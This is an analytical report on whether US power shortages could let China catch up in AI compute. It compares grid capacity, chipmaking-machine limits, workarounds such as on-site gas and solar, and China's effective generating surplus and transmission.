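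Dylan Patel thinks AI could progress fast enough for the United States to win without anyone building human-level AI. In his account, the outcome depends on whether AI earns enough, soon enough, to pay for the next round of data centers. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by $4 billion in January 2026 and $6 billion in February. If growth like that continues, US companies can keep outspending Chinese ones, but if it stops, China could overtake them even without a US power shortage.

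### Dylan Patel's forecast of the next bottleneck

Dean expects US power limits to tighten after 2030. Dylan Patel expects them to loosen well before then, because the supply of chips will stop growing fast enough to strain the power supply. He thinks that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit on AI compute worldwide will be the number of EUV machines.

He works it out from the chips in a 1 GW data center:

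- Nvidia's newest chips for such a site, the Rubin generation, need about 55,000 of the most advanced silicon wafers. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips raise the total to about 2 million.
- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year. Chips for 1 GW therefore take about three and a half machines working for a year.
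- Chipmakers have 250 to 300 machines. ASML makes about 70 a year now and might reach slightly over 100 by 2030, for a total of about 700.
- If all 700 worked on AI, they could produce chips for 200 GW a year.

Three and a half of ASML's machines cost about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of the $50 billion data center that depends on them. Customers would pay for more. But the machines have thousands of specialized suppliers, and Dylan Patel thinks Carl Zeiss, which makes their mirrors, has fewer than a thousand people on that work. Neither ASML nor its suppliers believe that demand will grow as much as AI companies say. Customers' willingness to pay hasn't shortened the wait for these machines much, so it may not shorten every wait for power either.

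If he is right, the limit favors the United States. Its companies can buy chips from factories that use EUV machines, while China would have surplus electricity but few good chips to run with it.

But 200 GW a year is a very high limit. Suppose only half of the machines' capacity went to AI, and the United States kept the 70 percent share of AI data centers that Dylan Patel says it has now. US sites would receive chips for 70 GW each year. Adding the 20 to 30 percent he allows for cooling and other losses, they would need roughly 84 to 91 GW of new power a year, far more than the 51 GW that the United States added for all purposes in 2024. Chipmaking machines would limit US companies more than power only if US power construction sped up enormously or the companies built much more abroad.

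Dylan Patel's forecast is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's, although both are optimistic about US power. Epoch AI checks whether the United States can supply a total of 100 GW for AI by 2030. At the rate in the example above, the chips added in little more than a year would need that much. Epoch AI has therefore tested supply against too little demand if chip production grows as Patel thinks it could. But if Epoch AI is right about demand, EUV machines may not be the main limit by 2030.

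### The facts in dispute

The disagreements come down to these questions:

- **How much power will AI need in the United States?** Epoch AI projects 30 to 80 GW by 2030, uses 100 GW to be safe, and mentions other estimates of around 250 GW.
- **How long will data centers wait for it?** CSIS wants short-term policy to concentrate on speed-to-power. Dylan Patel thinks energy will stop being a big bottleneck within a couple of years, while Dean expects the worst of it after 2030.
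- **How much of China's electricity can serve AI?** A national surplus helps only if it reaches data centers reliably and cheaply enough to make up for less efficient chips.
- **How many good chips can China get, and when can it make its own?** Estimates for large-scale production run from the early to the late 2030s. Imports could matter sooner. McGuire calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold to China in 2026, would provide more compute than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029.
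- **How far do Chinese models trail, and how much of that is due to compute?** McGuire thinks compute is the only US advantage. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States is probably ahead in algorithms too, but that ideas leak too quickly for either country to build a large lead in them.
- **Would a US delay slow China as well?** Anthropic says Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of US ones. Dylan Patel expects this to get harder as US companies sell finished work and hide the reasoning behind it.
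- **When will AI reach the level that matters, and how fast will it improve after that?** An arrival in 2028 would leave China little time to replace foreign chipmaking machines. An arrival in 2035 might leave it enough.

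## How large the US shortfall is and how far it can be worked around

Forecasts of how much power US data centers will add by 2030 run from about 25 GW to about 260 GW. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI will grow, and they count different things.

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028 to train and serve models. Epoch AI projects that AI will need 30 to 80 GW by 2030 and uses 100 GW as a deliberately high test. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher figures, but for all US data centers, not just those for AI. It comes from Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, which forecasts US data centers building by building and checks the result against chip production and AI revenue. The paper forecasts that data centers will add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW "by 2030". The second figure only makes sense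 as one year's additions, because the paper also forecasts that sales of on-site generating equipment will pass 50 GW a year by 2029. If yearly additions grow in a straight line, they total about 260 GW from 2026 through 2030.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has the lowest forecast. Its November 2026 outlook puts the electricity use of the world's data centers at about 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, so the increase equals 59 GW of continuous demand worldwide. For the United States, IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that total demand will rise by nearly 2 percent a year, with data centers responsible for about half of the growth. Their share through 2030 works out to roughly 25 GW of continuous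 demand.

A small part of the difference arises because the IEA forecasts average use while SemiAnalysis forecasts capacity, and AI hardware in training draws only 70 to 80 percent of its rated maximum. A larger part comes from their assumptions about the shortage. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that its outlook has stayed close to the previous year's, despite booming investment, because energy and equipment bottlenecks are holding back construction. Its low figure therefore isn't evidence that power is plentiful. SemiAnalysis assumes that companies will find ways around the same bottlenecks.

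They would also need $13 trillion to build 260 GW, at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects $4 trillion of data center spending, enough for 80 GW at that price. The SemiAnalysis forecast can come true only if AI revenue keeps growing at roughly its recent pace.

Announced projects are a poor guide to which forecast is better. Morales reports that the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. But in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts (MW), and only half of those to reach their planned power. On that estimate, only a quarter of the proposed data centers would reach their planned power.

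### What the grid can supply

OpenAI's figure of 51 GW of new US power capacity in 2024 refers to installed capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues tracked 40,000 generating units and conclude that the country is adding barely 15 GW of effective capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Factories, homes and electric cars also need some of that new capacity.

Gas plants would add the most effective capacity, but the country will complete less than 10 GW of them in each of 2026 and 2027. Solar and batteries will each add over 20 GW of installed capacity a year, but much less effective capacity. Solar panels in one region all produce power during the same hours, so each new one does less to meet the evening peak. Similarly, once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover its four-hour shortages, the remaining risk is longer shortages, which another four-hour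 battery does little to reduce.

The size of the shortfall depends mainly on the demand forecast. If the United States has 70 percent of the world's AI data center capacity, it had about 21 GW at the end of 2025 and would have to add about 16 GW a year to reach 100 GW by 2030. If data centers got half of the new effective capacity, in line with their share of demand growth, the grid would supply 8 to 10 GW of the 16, leaving a gap of 6 to 8 GW a year. Under SemiAnalysis's demand forecast, the gap in 2030 alone would exceed 70 GW.

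Grid operators already report shortages. PJM, the largest, holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a later year. For 2027–28 it secured 134.5 GW, enough for a reserve of 14.4 percent above expected peak demand. That was about 6.5 GW short of its 20 percent target. Missing the target makes blackouts more likely in extreme weather and leaves no spare capacity for a large new customer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect spare capacity across the country to run out by 2027.

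The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid and forecasts demand ten years ahead. It expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW, or 24 percent, over that period, mostly because of data centers, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. A year earlier, NERC forecast growth of 132 GW. Robb (2026), testifying to Congress for NERC, said that 13 of its 23 areas face trouble securing enough supply.

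NERC's total covers every kind of customer in both the United States and Canada. It is based on projections that the industry submitted in mid-2025, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*, so it includes any projects that utilities wrongly expect to go ahead. Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, calls the assessment too pessimistic and argues that every region could meet its summer peak in 2030 if data centers need less power than expected and NERC corrects three other sets of assumptions. That is possible, but these corrections would all have to reduce the projected shortfall.

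Requests to the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, show how inflated the figures can be. As of October 2025, data centers had requested 143.5 GW of connections there, though total demand in Texas had never exceeded 85.9 GW. If Uptime's ratio of one-quarter applied, about 36 GW of that would be real, which is still more than 40 percent of the state's record demand.

### Why the wait is so long

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, an article in the technology and policy magazine *Works in Progress*, argues that the main problem is connecting power plants and data centers to the grid, more than any lack of energy. According to the article, when a developer wants to connect a new power plant, the grid operator simulates the network at peak demand with the plant added, finds the lines and equipment that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. If the developer accepts, the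 operator works out the physical connection and sends a second estimate. The utility starts building only after both sides sign an agreement. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Reaching a signed agreement alone took about 34 months.

Data centers join a separate queue that works in a similar way. Operators take requests in the order they arrive and charge almost nothing for them, so developers submit speculative ones and request connections for the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies of projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. One wind farm's bill for upgrades rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started running.

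Faster studies would help less than these figures suggest. In PJM about 57 GW of generation has cleared its studies. But since 2020 developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, largely because they couldn't get permits, equipment or financing.

Equipment is slow to arrive even for projects that have permits and money. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait at three to four years for gas turbines and for the transformers that raise a power plant's voltage to the grid's. The wait used to be about 18 months. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, gives five years for turbines and two to three for transformers. Estimates vary with the equipment model and with how much of the queue the buyer can skip. Ontiveros and colleagues also report a surge of turbines on the resale market, which should shorten the wait for some buyers.

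These delays reach data centers through their utilities. A utility may promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. It often pays no penalty, even if the customer has put up large sums as security.

Local opposition can stop even a data center project that has enough power. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centers in almost all of them (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) identifies one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota, and reports that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

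The complaint that data centers raise electricity bills has some basis. The cost of PJM's capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, and a report for the Virginia legislature found that data centers could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill. A company can address this complaint by generating its own power, but gas turbines add to the air pollution that residents also complain about. Developers can also move to places with less opposition, as long as enough of these have land, gas and fiber-optic lines.

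### On-site gas

The most common way to work around limited grid power is to burn gas at the data center. xAI's first Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines and ran the site on them until the utility finished its upgrades.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028, or more than 40 GW. Developers who choose it mostly want power by 2027 or 2028, but grid connections often slip toward 2030. These developers avoid the queue for large turbines by buying reciprocating engines, which work like ship engines, and fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Finding alternatives to GE Vernova's and Siemens's turbines "proved far easier than many had feared".

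AI companies have also made on-site power cheaper by accepting more interruptions. Operators traditionally design data centers to run 99.999 percent of the time, which requires a lot of spare machinery on a private power plant. Meta is targeting 99 percent at many of its new AI sites, which allows up to 88 hours of downtime a year, and these sites have no backup generators. Leaving out the generators saves about $1 billion on a 1 GW site.

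Some sites combine grid power with their own generation. Under rules that ERCOT's board approved in June 2026, a data center that needs 1,000 MW can connect to the Texas grid if it never draws more than, say, 100 MW, and it generates the rest itself. This lets a developer start with the power the grid can spare and add more as each generator arrives.

The IEA is much less optimistic about on-site power. The newsletter summary reports that developers had proposed 70 GW of on-site capacity but were building only 5.6 GW, nearly all of it in the United States. Reaching 40 GW by 2028 would take about seven times the amount under construction. That is possible because small gas generators can start running within two years of an order, but developers would have to begin most of the work by early 2027.

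The IEA also worries about reliability and fuel supply. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* points out that AI data centers have large, rapid swings in demand, which can push on-site generators to their technical limits. These swings happen because thousands of chips training one model start and pause together, within milliseconds. A public grid spreads the swings over hundreds of power plants, but an isolated site must absorb them with a few generators and some batteries.

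### Solar with batteries

Solar panels and batteries are easier to buy than turbines. US factories could make 55 GW of panels a year by mid-2025, more than the country was installing. Permits, installation and grid connections hold solar back, so some analysts propose building it off the grid, beside the data center. Epoch AI cites a report that found room for more than 1,000 GW of such projects in the Southwest, each taking about two years.

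Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues tested the idea in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), using a model they published in November. They modeled a data center with 100,000 H100 chips, which needs about 131 MW, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. At each location they compared a grid connection, a private gas plant with diesel backup, and two designs for solar with batteries. One solar design converts its output to alternating current, which public grids use. The other keeps the direct current that panels, batteries and chips all use, which makes it 18 percent cheaper on average. The private systems had to meet the site's full demand in 99 percent of hours.

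Renting out an H100 brings in about $2.40 an hour, so an owner loses that much for every hour a chip is idle for lack of power. Newkirk and colleagues then added this loss to the lifetime cost of electricity, assuming that solar takes two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state.

The grid is usually cheapest if the model ignores the computing lost while waiting for power. When the model includes that loss, direct-current solar is cheapest at 85 percent of locations and the grid at the other 15 percent. If gas plants take three years, solar is cheapest at 55 percent, gas at 35 percent and the grid at 9 percent.

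By the study's figures, a one-year delay costs about as much as paying extra for solar power for ten years. At $2.40 an hour each, 100,000 chips earn $2.1 billion a year. Direct-current solar in West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston, which adds roughly $200 million a year for a site of this size.

The result depends heavily on solar being faster than gas. Newkirk and colleagues assumed that small jet-derived turbines take about four years, like large plants, although Epoch AI found that small turbines can take 18 to 24 months. They also left out the reciprocating engines and fuel cells that developers are buying to save time. If those run within two years, solar loses most of its speed advantage. Newkirk and colleagues also assumed that the owner loses rent on every chip throughout construction. A company that expects late power can use its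 chips elsewhere or order them later, so it loses less.

Solar has practical problems too. Some of the protective equipment for large direct-current systems isn't yet on the market. A 1 GW data center running day and night would need several gigawatts of panels, and each gigawatt covers about 30 square kilometers. Cloudy spells matter more than average sunshine. A site in Colorado and one in northern California get nearly the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the Californian one, which has much worse stretches of fog. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar.

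### Using spare power on the grid

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so it has unused capacity the rest of the time. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Data centers could use this spare power if they drew less from the grid during peaks, an arrangement called demand response. To do so, they could pause some work, run on batteries or start backup generators.

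A 2025 Duke University study estimated that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if data centers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25 percent, or 126 GW if they cut it by 1 percent. A 0.25 percent cut equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, though in practice data centers would make partial cuts spread over about 85 hours. A month has 730 hours, so a data center that connects one month sooner gains more computing time than it would lose to such cuts in 30 years.

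This estimate is compatible with the SemiAnalysis finding that spare capacity will run out by 2027, because SemiAnalysis measures spare capacity at peak demand, when flexible data centers would cut back. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that demand response could free up tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow it in the near term. Epoch AI doubts that anyone can predict how such a new method would work at close to 100 GW. Spare generating capacity also doesn't help a data center if its local power line or substation is full.

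Companies and grid operators have taken small first steps. Google has agreed to cut its power use in Indiana and Tennessee when needed. Under the new Texas rules, a data center can connect at full size if, until the utility builds more lines, it lets ERCOT reduce its power when existing ones are overloaded. A 150 MW site might drop to 100 MW, for example. This kind of agreement addresses crowded local lines, at least in Texas.

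Developers can also use spare power in different places by training one model at several data centers at once, with the sites sharing their results over fiber-optic lines. Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart. It expects the largest runs to need 4 to 16 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, and no single site now under construction would supply that much.

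Splitting a training run across sites lets a company use ten connections of 1 GW, which are easier to get than one of 10 GW. It doesn't reduce the total power the run needs, so it helps more with local shortages than with a national one. Epoch AI thinks developers will build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to splitting runs.

### Building abroad

If US sites can't get power fast enough, US companies can put their chips in other countries, though the US would lose some control over the chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* argues for doing this with partners, so that democracies build computing capacity together.

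Building abroad lets a company short of power avoid delays particular to the United States, because it deals with different grids, permits and local authorities. A data center in Norway, for example, doesn't wait in PJM's queue. Building abroad avoids only some equipment delays, however. The data center may still wait for a turbine or transformer, because the same few manufacturers supply the whole world. US customers accounted for only 20 to 40 percent of revenue at the three largest turbine makers in 2024.

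US companies have already started using data centers abroad, mostly on a modest scale. OpenAI uses a 42 MW site in Norway, and Microsoft will use one in Sines, Portugal, that Epoch AI expects to reach 470,000 H100e in September 2027. OpenAI will also use the largest foreign site for a US developer, a data center in the United Arab Emirates owned by the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI projects that this site will grow from 250,000 H100e in December 2026 to 2 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, the largest US site in the same projection, would have 3.7 million by then.

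The Gulf therefore offers US companies far more compute than these European sites, but at greater risk. War with Iran in 2026 disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the region's oil and gas. In April Epoch AI judged a long crisis probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing, though it could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A Gulf government could also use its control over the data centers to bargain with Washington, or give Chinese firms more access to the chips than the United States wants. Sites in allied democracies carry less of this risk, but they would have to be much larger to make up for a serious US shortfall.

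### What has happened so far

The largest US data centers have been growing faster, which suggests that the power shortage is not yet holding back the frontier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of more than 500 systems, found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI, the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW, and xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 946 MW by June 2026.

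Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has since passed it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). These figures count only the power for computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80 percent to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster than its power capacity, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt.

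Plans for the next two years imply slower growth in the size of the largest site. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest in Epoch AI's ranking, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's level, it would be about 3,800 MW by May 2028. Fairwater also appears to be running late, since Epoch AI had forecast in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that it would be fully operational by September 2027.

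This may be an early sign of the power shortage, but there are other explanations. Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in two years or less, so a larger site could still start in early 2027 and finish in time to restore the trend. Companies may also prefer several medium-sized sites to one giant site. Epoch AI doesn't give a reason for Fairwater's later date, and the design may have changed between the two forecasts.

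The record for the largest site can also understate a shortage, because it follows the projects that the richest companies most want to finish, and a shortage would delay smaller ones first. OpenAI's Stargate program is a broader measure. In April 2026 it had 0.3 GW running, all of it in Abilene, and six more US sites under construction. By November, Abilene alone had reached about 0.824 GW. Epoch AI projects that the program will exceed 9 GW by 2029, so most of its growth would have to come during the years when SemiAnalysis expects the grid to be shortest of power.

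Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. He blamed a lack of finished buildings close to power, so the problem was partly construction. He didn't say how many chips were idle, or for how long. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* reports that other large cloud companies told investors every quarter that capacity was limiting their growth, but "capacity" can mean chips and buildings as well as power. xAI brought power online faster than any of them in 2025, although several had far more money.

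## How much of China's new power can serve AI

Much of the alarm about Chinese electricity comes from the "electron gap" of 2024, when China added more than eight times as much capacity as the United States. China added even more in 2025, but its additions have slowed in 2026.

| New capacity, GW | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, wind and solar | about 356 | 434 | 170 |
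| China, everything else | about 73 | 116 | 80 |
| China, total | 429 | 550 | 250 |
| United States, total | 51 | 64 (projected) | – |

China added 550 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to China Electricity Council (the industry's association) figures reported in *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026). Solar made up 315 GW of that total and wind 119 GW, both records, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Wind and solar additions together rose 22 percent that year, according to the official count in Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026), which implies additions of about 356 GW in 2024.

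The council now expects more than 350 GW for all of 2026, according to 卢's *报告：2026年底中国非化石能源发电装机占比料约为63%* (2026). In July it expected about 400 GW, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). Solar explains most of the slowdown. The total in 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) implies that China added only about 130 GW of solar in the first ten months. One reason is that the government stopped guaranteeing fixed prices for renewable power. Construction of other plants has held up much better.

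Published totals for the capacity China added in 2025 differ by more than 100 GW because they measure different things. Some of the lowest, a little over 430 GW, include only wind and solar. The South China Morning Post's 445 GW covers only the first 11 months, so it leaves out the projects developers rushed to finish in December. Totals near 540 GW are the net growth of the whole fleet, which ended the year at 3,890 GW. The council's 550 GW counts all new plants, including any that replaced old ones. Global Energy Monitor tracks individual projects and probably misses most rooftop solar. It counts only about 2,914 GW in the entire Chinese fleet, according to Gas Processing News' *China's epic renewables boom lifts it into rare clean capacity club* (2026).

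The US projection for 2025 includes batteries, but China's total seems to leave them out, since the thermal, hydroelectric, nuclear, wind and solar plants listed in *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), an industry review by the credit-rating agency 联合资信, already add up to 3,890 GW. *Built to peak*, a review of Chinese coal power by the air-pollution research group CREA, reports that China also built 74 GW of energy storage in 2025. With storage included, China added about 624 GW, nearly ten times the US figure.

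### From installed to effective capacity

Planners at PJM count on 13 percent of solar capacity at peak demand, 34 percent of onshore wind, 78 percent of gas, 84 percent of coal and 95 percent of nuclear. CSIS applied these percentages to existing US power plants. The table below applies them to the capacity China added in 2025 and the US added in 2024, the year for which CSIS gives solar and wind separately. It applies the gas percentage to everything in the "other" row.

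| Source | Counted at peak | China 2025, installed GW | China 2025, effective GW | US 2024, installed GW | US 2024, effective GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 13% | 315 | 41 | 30 | 4 |
| Wind | 34% | 119 | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| Coal | 84% | 78 | 66 | – | – |
| Other | 78% | 38 | 29 | 16 | 12 |
| Total | | 550 | about 175 | 51 | 18 |

The US result is probably too high because much of the "other" row is batteries, which PJM rates below gas. If the 64 GW projected for 2025 had the same mix, it would provide about 23 GW of effective capacity.

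For 2025, the gap between Chinese and US additions is 486 GW of installed capacity but only about 150 GW of effective capacity. China still adds nearly eight times as much effective capacity as the United States, because solar inflates the US installed total too. If the United States adds only 15 GW of effective capacity a year, as SemiAnalysis estimates, China adds almost 12 times as much.

PJM's percentages apply only roughly to China. They reflect one region's weather and its trouble getting fuel to gas plants during winter storms, whereas China's demand set its latest records in summer. Solar also contributes less at the evening peak as its share of the grid grows, and it already makes up almost a third of Chinese capacity.

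China's own planners are more cautious. *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (廖, 2026) reports that in February the council expected more than 400 GW of new plants in 2026 to provide only about 100 GW of effective capacity. About 300 GW of the new plants would be wind and solar. If the other 100 GW counts at 80 percent, the wind and solar count at only about 7 percent. At the council's overall ratio of one-quarter, China's 2025 additions would provide about 140 GW of effective capacity instead of 175 GW.

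The council also expected peak demand to grow by about 100 GW in 2026, so the year's new plants would do little more than meet that growth. Most of any surplus for AI would have to come from China's existing plants.

### Testing the claims of a surplus

A reserve margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds peak demand. David Fishman, the electricity specialist quoted by Roytburg, said that China's had never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, against about 15 percent in US regions. China began 2026 with 3,890 GW installed, and the council forecast a peak of 1,570 to 1,630 GW, which implies a margin of 139 to 148 percent by installed capacity.

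By effective capacity it is far smaller. PJM's percentages give roughly:

- 1,293 GW from thermal plants, if all of them count as coal
- 59 GW from nuclear
- 218 GW from wind
- 156 GW from solar

CSIS gives no percentage for hydropower, but Chinese hydroelectric plants produced 38 percent of their maximum output in 2025. Counting them at that rate would add 172 GW and bring the total to about 1,900 GW. That is 19 percent above a peak demand of 1,600 GW, a margin close to that of the US.

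The estimated margin drops to about 3 percent if wind and solar count at only 7 percent. It rises to about 30 percent if full reservoirs let hydroelectric plants run at 80 percent during the summer peak, and batteries would raise it further. None of these assumptions brings the margin near 80 percent.

Fishman's claim holds up better outside peak hours. China's thermal plants ran for the equivalent of 4,147 hours at full output in 2025, less than half the year. Many of them could run much more without any new construction.

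Another common claim is that China will have 400 GW to spare by 2030. According to Yew and Wen, the government plans to add 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030. That averages 300 GW a year, little more than half the pace of 2025. At the council's ratio of one-quarter, the 1,500 GW would provide about 375 GW of effective capacity. At PJM's percentages, it would provide about 635 GW, assuming that the renewable two-thirds is split equally between wind and solar and that 80 percent of the remaining third counts as effective.

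If peak demand keeps growing by 100 GW a year and reaches 2,000 GW in 2030, effective capacity would exceed it by about 275 to 535 GW, so a surplus of 400 GW is plausible. But a grid needs spare capacity for breakdowns and extreme weather. A 15 percent reserve would require 300 GW, leaving between zero and about 235 GW for new users.

### How much AI would use

China's National Energy Administration expects computing centers to use 800 TWh in 2030, about 6 percent of the country's electricity (王, 2026, *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势*). They used about 170 TWh in 2025, according to Li. The increase equals 72 GW of continuous demand, or about 14 GW added each year.

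China's official forecast shows more growth in data centers' electricity use than the US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley laboratory projects for the US, where its reference case has use rising from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030. The official forecast is also far above one by the research firm BNEF, cited in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. BNEF expects data centers to use only 2 percent of China's electricity in 2030 and to account for 6 percent of the growth in demand, compared with about a fifth of the growth under the official forecast. The official forecast may partly reflect ambition, since computing centers can't use that much electricity unless they get the chips.

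China could meet even the demand in the official forecast. Its thermal plants could generate the extra 630 TWh by running about 410 more hours a year, a tenth more than now. The 72 GW would equal less than 5 percent of today's peak national demand. CREA counted 291 GW of coal plants that had permits or were under construction at the end of 2025, which would provide about 244 GW of effective capacity by PJM's rating.

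The bank Macquarie, cited by Ma, estimates that through 2030 AI in China will need only 1 to 5 percent as much power as the country added in the past five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent for the United States. But other users have already taken most of the power each country added. 丁 and colleagues report that in 2025 the growth in China's wind, solar and biomass output equaled 97 percent of the growth in its electricity use, half of which came from services and households. Macquarie's estimate is therefore better evidence that China can build enough for AI than that it already has power to spare.

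### Moving the power east

China's best sites for wind, sun and hydropower are mostly in the west, while many of its largest cities and factories are in the east. Ultra-high-voltage lines, which run at about 800 kilovolts or more, connect the two. Doubling a line's voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the energy lost as heat to a quarter. These lower losses make it practical to send electricity thousands of kilometers.

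By July 2026 China had 43 of these lines, and its regions could exchange more than 380 GW, according to the State Grid figures that Li cites. The energy administration puts the capacity at more than 340 GW and counts 25 lines that use direct current, the type best suited to long distances. In the United States, the largest long-distance corridors, at 765 kilovolts, carry only about 6 to 7 GW each.

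Chinese regions sent each other 998 TWh in 2025, almost a tenth of the country's electricity use. That averages 114 GW, or about 30 percent of the current transmission capacity between regions. Wind and solar farms can't keep a line at full capacity around the clock, so a line from the western deserts also needs coal plants or batteries at that end to deliver steady power to a data center.

China spent 639.5 billion yuan, about $95 billion, on its grid in 2025, and spending on direct-current projects rose by 26 percent. The total covers every kind of line, including those within cities, so only part of it went to long-distance lines.

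China's government wants 420 GW of long-distance transmission capacity by 2030, according to China Daily (2026). That is 40 to 80 GW more than today, depending on which current figure is right. The country also plans to build 1,500 GW of new power plants, so much of the new western power will have to be used in the west.

### Moving the data centers west

The national program Eastern Data, Western Computing tries to provide those users. Data is much easier to move than electricity, because a fiber-optic cable costs far less than an ultra-high-voltage line. Distance hardly matters for training a model, since nobody is waiting for a reply. Chatbots can also run far from their users, because a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through fiber and back, while a chatbot often takes seconds to answer.

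Since May 2025 a wind or solar farm has also been able to supply a single customer through its own line, which China calls direct green power. According to 联合资信, if the project also connects to the public grid, the customer must use at least 60 percent of what the farm could generate, and the farm can normally sell no more than 20 percent to the grid. The farm must also meet at least 30 percent of the customer's electricity needs, rising to 35 percent by 2030.

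For a data center that draws 100 MW around the clock, 35 percent of annual electricity use is about 307 million kilowatt-hours. At the average output of Chinese solar farms in 2025, generating that much would take about 280 MW of panels. At noon on a sunny day, the panels could produce almost three times what the data center draws, and the owner would have to store, sell or waste the surplus. At night the data center would run on batteries or the public grid. The grid would still supply up to 65 percent of its electricity over the year, much of it from coal.

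The rules also allow projects with no grid connection, but these need enough storage or backup to get through the night and long spells of bad weather. By the end of September 2026, officials had approved 12 direct-supply projects for computing centers, and 24 provinces had published their own rules. Direct supply is still too new to provide much of the electricity China uses for AI.

Companies are also building data centers outside China's west. The country's first 100,000-chip AI cluster built entirely with domestic technology is in Zhengzhou, a large city in central China. Cheap electricity is only one reason to choose a site, and a western data center without customers or good chips would sit idle.

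### What makes the surplus hard to use

China already wastes some of its renewable power. When a region produces more than it can use, store or send elsewhere, grid operators tell wind and solar farms to cut their output. The average solar farm ran for the equivalent of 1,088 hours at full output in 2025, 113 fewer than in 2024, and the average for wind farms fell by 148 hours. 联合资信 attributes these declines partly to weaker wind and sunlight and partly to the cuts. A nearby data center could use some of the wasted power, but that power comes mostly in sunny or windy hours, and leaving chips idle the rest of the time is expensive. The power is better suited to charging batteries or running work that can wait.

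Using idle coal plants instead would conflict with China's climate policy. CREA calculates that the country's 2030 target leaves no room for growth in the power industry's emissions. It also reports that clean energy met all the growth in demand in 2025 while coal generation fell. If AI grew as fast as officials expect, the country would have to build clean power faster, add more storage or let coal plants run longer. Fishman called the last option "not preferable" but "doable".

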